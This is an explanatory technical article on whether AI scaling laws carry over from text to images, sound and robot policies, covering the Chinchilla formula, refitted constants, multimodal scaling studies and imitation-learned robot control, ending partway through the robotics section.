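# Whether AI scaling laws hold when models must see, hear and act in the physical world

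## What a scaling law predicts and what would count as a breakdown

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a machine-learning model's error from the amount of computation and data used to train it and the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. Researchers train a series of small and medium-sized models, plot the error of each, and fit a curve to the points. They then extend the curve to predict the error of larger models that nobody has trained yet. AI developers use these predictions to choose the size of their next model, and many forecasts of AI progress extend the same curves.

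The best-measured scaling curves describe language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. Systems that take in images, video and sound, or that move a robot's arm, may or may not follow the same kind of curve. Stating that question precisely requires the formula and some agreement about what would count as a breakdown.

### The formula

The usual form of a scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which most people call Chinchilla, after the model it introduced.

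L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a model's error in predicting held-out data. For a language model, it is the average surprise at the next token (a word or fragment of one), measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gave the true next token a probability of e⁻², or about 14 percent. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants, and fitting the law means finding their values.

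E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because the next word is never fully predictable. The reducible loss is the sum of A/N^α, the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β, the penalty for training it on finite data. The exponents α and β set how fast these penalties shrink. If α is 0.35, each doubling of the parameters removes about a fifth of the remaining model-size penalty. On logarithmic axes, each penalty is a straight line whose steepness is its exponent.

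Training compute, C, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. It is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derive the six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to about six per parameter per token. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in full for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the approximation was within about 10 percent for all of them.

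### A worked example

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute, C, is about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. An earlier model, Gopher, used roughly the same compute with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

The constants need some care. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published figure and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting routine had stopped too early. They also found that the paper printed β as 0.28 where the unrounded value was 0.2849, which sounds harmless and inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. Their own constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Here are the three terms, in nats per token, with totals rounded after adding:

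| Term | Chinchilla, original unrounded fit | Chinchilla, refit | Gopher, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Model-size penalty, A/N^α | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.050 |
| Data penalty, B/D^β | 0.142 | 0.075 | 0.132 |
| Predicted loss, L | 1.921 | 1.974 | 2.000 |

Under the refit, 92 percent of Chinchilla's predicted loss is irreducible. Using ten times the compute, and scaling model size and data equally, would cut the reducible part by a third but the total by less than 3 percent, from 1.974 to 1.921. The same improvement can look like steady progress on a chart of reducible loss and like stagnation on a chart of total loss.

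The two Chinchilla fits agree on the total loss to within 3 percent, but their estimates of the data penalty differ by a factor of nearly two. A fit can therefore get the loss about right while attributing too much or too little of it to limited data. This matters for any forecast in which data and model size grow at different rates, as they usually do in robotics.

### Why the best curve is an envelope

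The same compute budget can train a small model on a lot of data or a large model on little. As training compute increases, the small model's loss drops early, then flattens at a level set by its size. The large model uses more compute per token, so its loss is higher at first, but it eventually falls below the small model's. When many such runs are plotted together, their lower edge forms a curve called the envelope, which shows the lowest loss reached at each level of compute. People usually mean this curve when they say that loss falls with compute. A run above the envelope may only mean that its compute was divided badly between model size and data.

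Hoffmann and colleagues found the lowest loss for each amount of compute by training models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, with four training lengths for each size. They checked the result by fixing nine compute budgets and varying the model size within each. At every budget, loss had a clear minimum at an intermediate model size.

Substituting C/(6N) for D and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero shows that the minimum is where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that point, increasing model size or data by the same small percentage lowers loss by the same amount. For Chinchilla, both sides are 0.028. For Gopher, the left side is 0.017 and the right side is 0.048, so a smaller model trained on more data would have reached a lower loss with the same compute.

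Along the envelope, the reducible loss falls with compute C as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where the exponent is about −0.18 with the refitted constants. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes roughly 49 times the compute.

The best-known by-product is a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule minimises only training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers now deliberately train small models on far more tokens than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. They have a further reason to do this when a model must run in real time on a robot.

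### How the law was established on text

Kaplan and colleagues did the founding work in 2020, training models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss followed straight lines on logarithmic axes, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent. They advised putting most new compute into size. For ten times the budget, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data.

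The 2022 paper showed that this advice was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule (how the size of training updates shrinks over time) for runs of every length, which made short training look worse than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run, trained over 400 models, and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, then scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent.

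Both results are now several years old, but the 2022 one has held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the 2022 paper was ambiguous about the sizes of its models, by as much as 15.2 percent. They reran the analysis under three interpretations of those sizes, and the ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 to 1 each time.

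A scaling law is an empirical fit over a measured range, not a law of physics. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns against treating the exponents as universal, because they can change with details as minor as data preprocessing. Hoffmann and colleagues saw some curvature in their envelope, where fits to the lower, middle and upper thirds gave different slopes.

Extrapolation makes the problem worse. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four published sets of training runs for alternative constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. Depending on the dataset, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. These results are for text, where data are plentiful and the runs are clean.

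### What changes with new senses and a body

A policy is a model that takes in observations, such as camera images and joint positions, and outputs actions. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations, so its loss, the gap between the policy's action and the demonstrator's, is much like a language model's. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error on a score for the outcome, and the natural thing to plot is often that score.

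A world model predicts what will be observed next, often given the actions taken. The term is used loosely. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and compact predictors used for control. The survey notes that a model that generates plausible video may be useless for manipulation if its predictions do not reflect the robot's actions.

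The first of four reasons to doubt that curves from text carry over unchanged is that the data are different. Kaplan and colleagues said they did not know which of their results depended on the structure of language. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) soon found that a constant plus a power law also fits results for images and video, with exponents that vary by modality (the kind of data).

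The web already held trillions of words when language models arrived, but robot data mostly have to be made. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that each real attempt takes time, equipment, energy, and often a person to supervise or reset the scene. C includes none of this because it measures only arithmetic. D is also harder to interpret, since consecutive frames of one recording are nearly identical and a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand separate scenes.

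A robot's action changes what its cameras see next, whereas a model's predictions don't change the held-out text it is tested on. If a gripper closes a centimetre early and nudges the cup, the next image shows a scene that no demonstrator produced. The policy is less accurate there, so its next action is likely to be worse. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a textbook, calls these compounding errors. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, concludes that a policy can have a low imitation error in the expert's situations and a large one in the situations it brings about itself. A scaling law fitted to the expert's recordings measures only the first of these errors.

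The last reason is that the formula has no term for how long a model takes to answer, and a larger model usually takes longer on the same hardware. The scene changes while the model computes, and Gao and colleagues point out that a well-chosen target can be out of date before the arm reaches it. It is now less clear how much this limits model size. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a robot policy around a pretrained model of 552 billion parameters and report a median latency of 216 milliseconds per action chunk, a short sequence of movements issued together. A very large model can therefore control a robot, but it acts on a view about a fifth of a second old. That delay hardly matters for folding a towel, though it might matter a good deal for catching a ball.

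### Four kinds of breakdown

People who disagree about whether scaling "breaks down" often mean different things by the phrase. Four outcomes matter here.

In a *change of slope*, the formula still fits, but with a different exponent from the one measured on text. This is the mildest outcome on paper, but it can be severe in practice. With the text exponent of 0.18, halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute. With half that exponent, it takes about 2,400 times. The line would stay straight, but progress along it would take more compute than anyone would be willing to use. A steeper slope is equally possible and would reduce the compute needed.

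A plateau occurs when the loss is close to its floor or one of the inputs has run out. The scaling formula predicts both. With Chinchilla's data fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, the refitted formula gives a loss that never falls below 1.892, however large the model grows. More data would lower that limit, but no amount of any input can bring the loss below the floor on the same task.

Useful progress can continue after the loss reaches its floor. Henighan and colleagues retrained image-generating models to classify images, and classification kept improving with model size even after the loss on generating images had levelled off.

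A *bend* is a breakdown in which a single power law plus a constant no longer fits, even within one domain and one method. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes such curves as straight segments on logarithmic axes with smooth joints between them. Runs that all lie before a joint give little indication of the slope after it. A possible example in robotics comes from *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of robot world models, in which a formula whose exponent drifts with compute predicted the errors of the two largest models two to three times more accurately than a plain power law did.

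The link between loss and task performance can be weak, so that loss keeps falling as predicted but the model still fails at the tasks. Kaplan and colleagues raised this as an open question in 2020, and it remains a problem for text. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse.

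*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), however, cites work in which pretraining loss did correspond to capability across model sizes and architectures, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. Both findings can be true, because two models with equal loss can get equal scores even if scores change too irregularly with loss to be extrapolated. Keeping the data the same is hard for robots, because a new body or camera position usually brings new data.

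Averages can also hide rare, catastrophic failures in a model whose mean performance improves smoothly, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes. Such failures may be noise in a chatbot's average, but a robot that drops one pan of hot oil in a thousand could burn someone despite its good average.

### When a curve ends and when a new one begins

All four outcomes concern a single curve, which describes one method trained on one kind of data. If the method changes, the constants must be fitted again. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025), which studies models that learn from images and text together, reports separate constants for dense designs, which use all their parameters on every token, and sparse designs, which use only some.

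A predicted limit on scaling can come from the training method, as happened with text models. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their own equations would contradict each other at around 10⁴ petaflop-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. They conjectured that language models might reach their maximum performance there. The conflict arose because their recipe added data so slowly as compute grew. Chinchilla's recipe adds data much faster, which removes the source of the conflict, and Chinchilla itself was trained with nearly that much compute.

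If an existing curve has flattened, a forecaster should expect very little improvement from more compute on the same recipe. Further progress then depends on a new invention, and the fitted curve can't be used to predict when that will come. If a new method has already appeared, the forecaster has to fit a new curve, usually from few points over a short range. Those early points may also mislead, because the best method at small scale is often no longer the best at large scale, as Caballero and colleagues note.

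Drawing one line through the best robot result of each year, whatever the method, is a mistake because it mixes the effects of added compute and new ideas. Extending that line assumes that new ideas will keep arriving at the same rate. Conversely, if policies trained on teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot to record demonstrations, stop improving, that is evidence about teleoperation data and the methods that use them, but it doesn't show what the same compute would do with video of human hands.

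## Scaling on images, video and sound

### One modality at a time

In 2020, Henighan and colleagues trained the same type of network, the transformer, on photographs, video, captioned images and computer-generated mathematics problems. Each model predicted the next token, just as a language model does. In images of up to 32 by 32 pixels, a token was the brightness of one colour in one pixel, so an 8-by-8 picture became 192 tokens. For larger pictures and video, a separate network first compressed each image into a grid of codes, and the transformer predicted the codes. The video collection was small, with about 100 hours from the web.

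The usual formula fitted every domain, with the slopes below. The third column follows from the second.

| Data | Compute exponent of reducible loss | Compute needed to halve reducible loss | Exponent of best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 38 times | 0.64 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.16 | 76 times | 0.75 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 1,000 times | 0.65 |
| Images, 64 × 64 pixels, as 256 codes | 0.11 | 550 times | 0.64 |
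| Images, 64 × 64 pixels, as 1,024 codes | 0.12 | 320 times | 0.70 |
| Captions followed by images | 0.15 | 100 times | 0.70 |
| Video, as codes | 0.14 | 140 times | 0.71 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.17 | 59 times | 0.69 |

For text, the same study gives an exponent of 0.048. This looks far shallower because it describes the total loss, as the study could not produce a meaningful estimate of the floor for text. The refitted Chinchilla constants provide a fairer comparison, with an exponent of 0.18 for reducible loss, which means that halving it takes 49 times the compute. Compared with that figure, images and video improve at about the same rate as text or noticeably more slowly.

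The first three rows describe the same photographs at different resolutions, and the exponent nearly halves across them. The exponent for images therefore depends on both resolution and encoding, which makes vision studies harder to compare.

The last column is much more uniform, with the best model size growing roughly as C^0.7 in every domain, including text. The agreement across domains is probably more reliable than the exponent itself. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar value for text that turned out to be too high, and the value for images and video may be too high for the same reason.

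At 8 by 8 pixels, models with a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the fitted loss floor, so there was almost nothing left to learn. On mathematics problems harder than any in training, larger models did better, but only by as much as expected from their better scores on ordinary problems, so size gave them no additional ability to go beyond the training data.

Scaling studies of sound came later. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained models of 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters on seven kinds of data, including speech that a separate network had turned into 50 codes per second. Combining their fitted exponents for model size and data gives a compute exponent of about 0.14 for speech, 0.10 for text and 0.065 for images. With this recipe, speech improved faster with compute than text did, and images improved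 more slowly. The order is more trustworthy than the values, because their model-size exponent for text is 0.18, about half of Chinchilla's, although they describe the two fits as similar.

### Why the slopes might differ

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposed that the scaling exponent depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, d, which is the number of independent ways the data can vary. Photographs of a cup on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but only the cup's angle changes between them, so d is 1. If a lamp lighting the cup also moves along a rail, d is 2.

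Their argument starts with a model approximating a smooth function of d variables, each running from 0 to 1. The model divides the d-dimensional cube of inputs into small cells of width s and fits a simple function in each. There are N = s^(−d) cells, and N stands in for the number of parameters. If the model uses one flat value per cell, its error is proportional to s and its squared error to s², which equals N^(−2/d). Many neural networks produce sloping pieces instead of flat ones, which makes the error proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

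The predicted model-size exponent is therefore α ≈ 4/d. Halving the cell width takes 2^d times as many parameters, which is 16 times in four dimensions and about a million times in twenty. The lines on scaling plots run straight for so long because, in high dimensions, a huge increase in parameters only modestly changes how finely the model divides up its data.

To test the idea, Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, which let them set the dimension d. They also estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained network's last hidden layer, and the result was very close to 4/α, where α is the scaling exponent. Results from simple image classifiers also supported the idea. Language models fit much less well, since their exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53 and the measured dimension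 was at least 90.

This does not contradict the theory, which sets only a lower bound of 4/d on the exponent. The exponent can be larger if the function has some simple structure. For example, when a task splits into independent parts, the exponent depends on the dimension of the largest part, not the sum of their dimensions. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to falsify, since any exponent above 4/d is consistent with it.

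Solving the formula for the dimension d, using the slopes Henighan and colleagues found for photographs, gives about 17 at 8 by 8 pixels and 31 at 32 by 32. The increase makes sense because larger pictures show more detail. But without a separate measurement of d, these values only restate the slopes.

Sharma and Kaplan also suggested how a bend could arise. Data may vary widely in a few directions and only slightly in many others. A small model captures only the large variations. Once a model is large enough to capture the small ones too, the effective dimension rises and the slope becomes shallower. They did not test this explanation on real data.

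### Pictures as context for text

Large AI models increasingly learn from several modalities at once. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 such models, with roughly 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters, on plain text, captioned images and interleaved documents, which are web pages with the pictures left in place. Their total loss fell with compute, C, as C^(−0.049) on average. The exponent was −0.061 on captioned images, −0.046 on interleaved documents and −0.042 on plain text. The exponent for GPT-3, a text-only model, was −0.048.

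With an exponent of −0.049, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.049), or 0.893, which is a cut of about 11 percent. With an exponent of −0.061, the cut is 13 percent. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the cuts are 29 and 34 percent, so even the steepest of these curves stays fairly close to the average.

Design choices barely changed the scaling exponent. It was −0.0494 for late-fusion models, which first pass images through a separate encoder, and −0.0492 for early-fusion models, which feed image patches straight into the main network. It stayed between −0.046 and −0.049 when the mixture of captions, documents and text changed. These trends must eventually flatten, because they describe total loss and the same study estimates a minimum loss of 1.6 to 2.2, depending on the kind of data.

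These models take images as input but output only text, and their loss counts only text tokens, so being unable to predict an image does not increase it. Their results therefore show that predicting text with images as context scales like language, but they don't show that vision itself does.

In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the images in training data contribute anything. They trained pairs of models at six sizes, up to 3 billion active parameters. One model in each pair received real images, and the other received blank padding in the same positions, with identical text in the same order. Loss on plain text differed by at most 0.13 percent. On text that accompanied images, the models given blanks had 3.4 percent higher loss at the smallest compute budget and 8.1 percent higher loss at the largest. The advantage of real images grew roughly as C^0.25, where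 C is the compute budget. This suggests that larger models may make better use of what a camera records, although the budgets span only a factor of 24.

### The cost of mixing modalities

A model that learns two modalities has to share its parameters between them. Aghajanyan and colleagues wrote the joint loss for modalities i and j, with equal amounts of each, as:

L = ½(Lᵢ + Lⱼ) − Cᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ/N^αᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ/(Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^βᵢⱼ

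The bracket gives the average loss of two separate models. Cᵢⱼ is the largest reduction in loss that information common to both modalities could provide. The last two terms are the loss added by competition between the modalities, which shrinks as the model and the dataset grow. While this added loss exceeds the reduction, two separate models would do better. The *competition barrier* is the point where the two are equal.

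For speech and text, the fitted formula predicted that crossing the barrier would take the least compute with 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues had fitted the formula to models of at most 6.7 billion parameters, so the prediction went well beyond their data. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on slightly more than 45 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier. One successful prediction for one pair of modalities is weak evidence, but it suggests that some interference disappears in larger models.

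One modality's loss sometimes stopped falling for thousands of training steps while the combined loss kept falling smoothly. In one run, the speech loss stayed flat for about 15,000 steps. This happened less in larger models. A short flat stretch in one modality may therefore mean only that training is temporarily improving another modality instead.

More recent work attributes much of the harm to captions. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to produce both text and images. They compared training on 520 billion text tokens alone with training on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding raw video slightly improved predictions of ordinary web text, while adding captioned images made them worse. The caption collections that differed most from web text worsened predictions the most. The blank-image experiment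 fits this explanation, since removing the pictures and keeping their captions left the loss on plain text unchanged.

Text also helps models learn about images more than visual data helps them learn language. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, a 2026 study from Meta and Oxford, describes models trained on a fixed 50 billion tokens of visual data and up to 200 billion tokens of text. Adding text improved both image understanding and image generation. Captioning data slightly lowered language scores, and image-generation data made little difference to them.

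In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much more compute a model needs to match the text loss of a text-only model when it also trains on image-text data. With one, two or three image-text tokens added for every ten text tokens, the model needed about 4.7, 9.8 and 16.9 percent more total compute. These increases are smaller than the 10, 20 and 30 percent expected from simply adding those tokens. However, the estimate assumes that the scaling slope for text is the same in every mixture, so we can't use it to tell whether the compute penalty grows with scale.

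### Does vision need more data than language?

Interference between modalities hurts performance modestly, but a difference in the model size each one needs could hurt it much more. Tong and colleagues trained models of several sizes at several compute budgets and found the best size for each modality separately. For text, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.47 and the best amount of data as C^0.53, close to Chinchilla's equal split. For images, the exponents were 0.37 and 0.63, so most new compute should go into data.

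The best amount of training data grows faster with model size, N, for images than for text. It grows as N^(0.53/0.47), or about N^1.13, for text and as N^(0.63/0.37), or about N^1.70, for images, so the ratio of image data to text data grows as N^0.57. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters multiplies that ratio by 14, and going to 1 trillion multiplies it by 51. No single training plan suits both modalities at that size, so the developer must either give the model too little visual data or use far more compute than the text alone would justify.

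However, the figure of 51 is very sensitive to the data exponent for images. If the exponent were 0.60 instead of 0.63, the same arithmetic would give 13. The experiments also stop at around 10²¹ FLOP, while a trillion-parameter text model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would use 1.2 × 10²⁶. These results are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Sparse models narrow the gap between images and text. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token, so the total number of parameters can grow without adding computation per token. Tong and colleagues repeated the analysis on models that used one-sixteenth of their experts at a time, counting only the active parameters. The data exponent rose from 0.53 to 0.59 for text but only from 0.63 to 0.64 for images. On these figures,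 going from 1 billion to 1 trillion active parameters multiplies the ratio of image data to text data by about 10 instead of 51.

The gap narrows because the data needs of text change, while those of images stay the same. A plausible reason is that text requires a lot of stored knowledge, which inactive experts can hold with little extra computation. In a trained model with 256 experts per layer, many more specialised in text than in images, although the training method encouraged an even load.

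### Three additions to the standard formula

In October 2026, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues reported a different result from a larger set of experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, they carried out 268 training runs on text, images and audio. All the models were sparse, with 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters and up to 150 billion training tokens. For vision, the best model size and the best amount of data both grew as C^0.50, where C is training compute. For audio, the best model size grew as C^0.62 and the best amount of data as C^0.38.

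As compute grows, audio models benefit more from added parameters than from added data. The loss due to limited data falls quickly as data grows, with an exponent of 0.52, while the loss due to limited model size falls more slowly as the model grows, with an exponent of 0.32. After some growth in both, model size becomes the main limit. But SODA, an earlier study of dense audio models, found almost the reverse, with optimal model size growing as compute to the power of 0.37 and optimal data as compute to the power of 0.58. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that sparse models and cleaner recordings might explain the difference.

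Their formula keeps the Chinchilla form for each modality m but replaces N and D with effective values:

N_eff = N · exp(c_m(1 − h_m))

D_eff = U_m · φ(r_m) · exp(Σ v_k→m h_k)

Here h_m is the modality's share of all training tokens, U_m is its number of unique tokens and r_m is the number of passes over them. The sum runs over the other modalities, k.

The coefficient c_m measures how much of the model's capacity a modality loses by sharing the model with others. The fitted values are −0.46 for text, −0.85 for vision and −1.87 for audio. When a modality supplies a tenth of the tokens, text behaves as if the model had 66 percent of its parameters, vision as if it had 47 percent and audio as if it had 19 percent. Audio loses the most capacity, which is another reason to use a larger model for it. Text, images and audio went to nearly the same experts in nearly the same proportions, whereas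 Tong and colleagues found that experts partly specialized by modality.

The function φ(r) = 1 + R(1 − e^(−(r−1)/R)) converts r passes over the same data into an equivalent number of passes over fresh data. It equals 1 for a single pass and never exceeds 1 + R. For vision, the fitted R is 1.00, so the second pass is worth 63 percent of a pass over fresh data, the third 23 percent and the fifth 3 percent. For audio, R is 1.76, and the third and fifth passes are worth 43 and 14 percent.

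In the raw results, larger models did worse with five passes over 5 billion vision tokens than with one pass over 15 billion. The smallest models did almost as well with two passes over the same data as with fresh data, so a pilot study using only small models would miss the problem with repetition. Text can be repeated more safely, and earlier work found little harm in up to four passes. But sparse models overfit repeated data faster than dense ones, so some of the limit on repeating images and audio may come from the architecture.

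The gain, though small, is not zero. Khandelwal and colleagues used the formula to plan a hypothetical 120-billion-parameter model. The best plan called for 2.6 passes over the images and 5.3 over the audio, and left more than a third of the available text unused.

**Transfer between modalities.** The coefficient v_k→m measures how much data from modality k raises or lowers the usefulness of data in modality m. It is −0.56 from vision to text and −0.58 from text to vision. Adding 100 billion vision tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 50 billion text tokens. Vision hurts audio most, at −0.80. Audio's effects on text and vision are slightly positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

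The evidence for the three additions is uneven, and it is weakest for transfer, which produced the study's most quotable numbers. Removing the repetition term raised the typical fitting error by 49 percent, and removing shared capacity raised it by 38 percent. Removing transfer left the typical error practically unchanged, although the worst single error grew from 2.2 to 2.6 percent.

In a test on three new runs, including one with 12.6 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the formula predicted eight of nine losses to within 2.6 percent. The ninth prediction, for text loss in a run that started from a text-only model and trained it mostly on images and audio, was off by 6.7 percent. These percentages make the formula look slightly more accurate than it is, because they are relative to total loss, which includes an irreducible part. In the 12.6-billion-parameter run, the text prediction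 missed by 0.06, which is 2.5 percent of the total loss but about 12 percent of the reducible part.

### Why the studies disagree about vision

Whether vision needs more data than language, or a balanced split of compute between model size and data, seems to depend on what people count as vision. The table gives the exponents for the best split.

| Study | What the visual loss counts | Model size | Data |
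|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Image features recovered from noise | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, sparse | Image features recovered from noise | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Image codes and caption text | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shukor and colleagues | Caption text | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Wu and colleagues | Text that accompanies images | 0.62–0.69 | 0.31–0.38 |

The data exponent falls as text makes up more of the loss. The five rows come from four groups with different architectures and datasets, so the pattern could be a coincidence. But Khandelwal and colleagues have more direct evidence that the mixture matters. In half of their vision data, the model describes a picture, and in the other half it produces one from a description. The single figure of −0.58 covers both tasks, but when they fitted each separately, text helped with describing pictures (+0.40) and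 hindered producing them (−0.72).

The two papers also encode images differently. Khandelwal and colleagues turned each picture into codes from a vocabulary of about 131,000 and trained the model to predict the next code. Every unpredictable detail, down to the grain of a carpet, adds to this loss. Their fit gives an irreducible vision loss of 5.67, which accounts for most of the 6.2 to 6.5 observed in the test runs. Tong and colleagues used SigLIP 2, an existing image encoder that mainly keeps information about a picture's meaning. They added noise to its output and trained the model to remove it, with squared error as the loss.

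The choice of image encoder can change how a model scales. When Tong and colleagues added experts to a model that used SigLIP 2, its image loss kept falling. With a more conventional image compressor and the same number of active experts, the loss levelled off. From the compressor results alone, a researcher might have wrongly concluded that vision stops benefiting from additional experts.

Some of the disagreement may be imprecision. Khandelwal and colleagues report a model-size exponent of 0.50 for vision in their main results but 0.57 in their appendix, which would move the best data exponent from 0.50 to 0.53. Fits that left out the larger models gave values from 0.33 to 1.10. The method used to find the best split also matters. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu and colleagues applied two standard methods to the same runs and got model-size exponents for text of 0.65 and 0.58.

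The data exponents of 0.63 and 0.50 come from studies that measured different tasks in different units, so both could be right, but neither is a general exponent for vision. A cleaner test would train one family of models on the same pictures with both encodings and fit captions and images separately. Until someone does that, it would be unwise to apply either number to a robot policy, whose loss is computed on actions and may not include pictures or words.

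### Which kind of breakdown

In most of these results, the slope differs from that for text. It is sometimes steeper and sometimes shallower, and the choice of encoding can affect it as much as the modality does. None of these results suggest that prediction stops improving with scale when a model handles images or sound. However, the largest controlled runs are small by current standards, and video has been studied far less than still images.

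Plateaus do appear, but they have identifiable causes, including repeated data and enlarging only part of a system. *NaViL* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the second cause. It
combined language models of 0.5, 1.8 and 7 billion parameters with image encoders of 75 million to 2.4 billion. Enlarging only the language model kept lowering the loss along the usual line, but enlarging only the encoder helped less and less until the gain nearly vanished. The encoder size at which this happened grew with the language model. A team that enlarged only its image encoder would therefore see the loss level off, and might blame vision when the language model was too small.

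The best evidence for a bend in the scaling curve comes from tasks that need two modalities together. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained networks to predict the last digit of the sum of a handwritten digit and a spoken one. Neither digit alone helps predict the answer. They held the total amount of training data fixed and varied the share that came in matched pairs. Error stayed at chance until there were enough pairs, then dropped.

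In that task, the drop required at least about 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 exposures to pairs, counting repeats. No number of unpaired images and recordings lowered this part of the loss. When all the pairs came first in training, the networks learned the sum but forgot it by the end. A second task, judging whether a sentence is true of two photographs, had a similar but less exact threshold, at a median of roughly 2,550 pairs.

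These are small classification tasks, and larger models trained on web data may pass such thresholds without anyone noticing. The thresholds may matter more for physical skills if those skills depend on sight and touch recorded at the same moment, since such recordings are scarce. A curve fitted to the first 2,000 pairs in the digit task would have been flat, and a forecaster relying on it would have wrongly concluded that more data would not help.

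## Robots and vehicles trained by imitation

Most robot policies learn by imitation, and several groups have measured how their performance changes with more data, larger models or more compute. Most of the resulting curves show improvement with scale. But they cover narrow ranges, and most show the effect of adding data, which makes them hard to use in a forecast based on compute.

### How a policy learns to copy

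A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy built on a large model already trained on images and text, called the backbone. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, LingBot-VLA, which controls two-armed robots.

Training begins with a recording of a person steering the arms through a task such as stacking bowls. The training program picks a moment in the recording and gives the model the images from three cameras, the written instruction and the current state of the robot's joints. The model must output an action chunk, here the next 50 actions.

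The backbone encodes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, generates the chunk by flow matching. In training, the action expert receives a blend of the person's chunk A and a chunk of random noise ε, sA + (1 − s)ε, where s is a random number between 0 and 1. It learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the person's chunk, and its loss is the squared error of that prediction. When the robot is working, the action expert starts from pure noise and adjusts it over a few steps, each in the direction it predicts, until it has a usable chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

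Starting from noise is useful because people do the same task in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrators reach around a cup from the left and half from the right. A network trained to output a single chunk with the lowest squared error would learn the average of the two routes, which goes straight into the cup. A network that starts from random noise can output one route or the other.

Scaling studies of policies trained by imitation plot either action error or success rate. Action error is the gap between the policy's actions and a person's on recordings held out of training, so researchers can calculate it for every model without running a robot. Measuring success rate requires a robot, many trials and someone to reset the scene.

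Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, found that squared error on held-out demonstrations often failed to track performance on the real robot, so they had people score the robot's trials instead. One reason to expect this mismatch is that small errors can add up over a task, which held-out recordings don't show.

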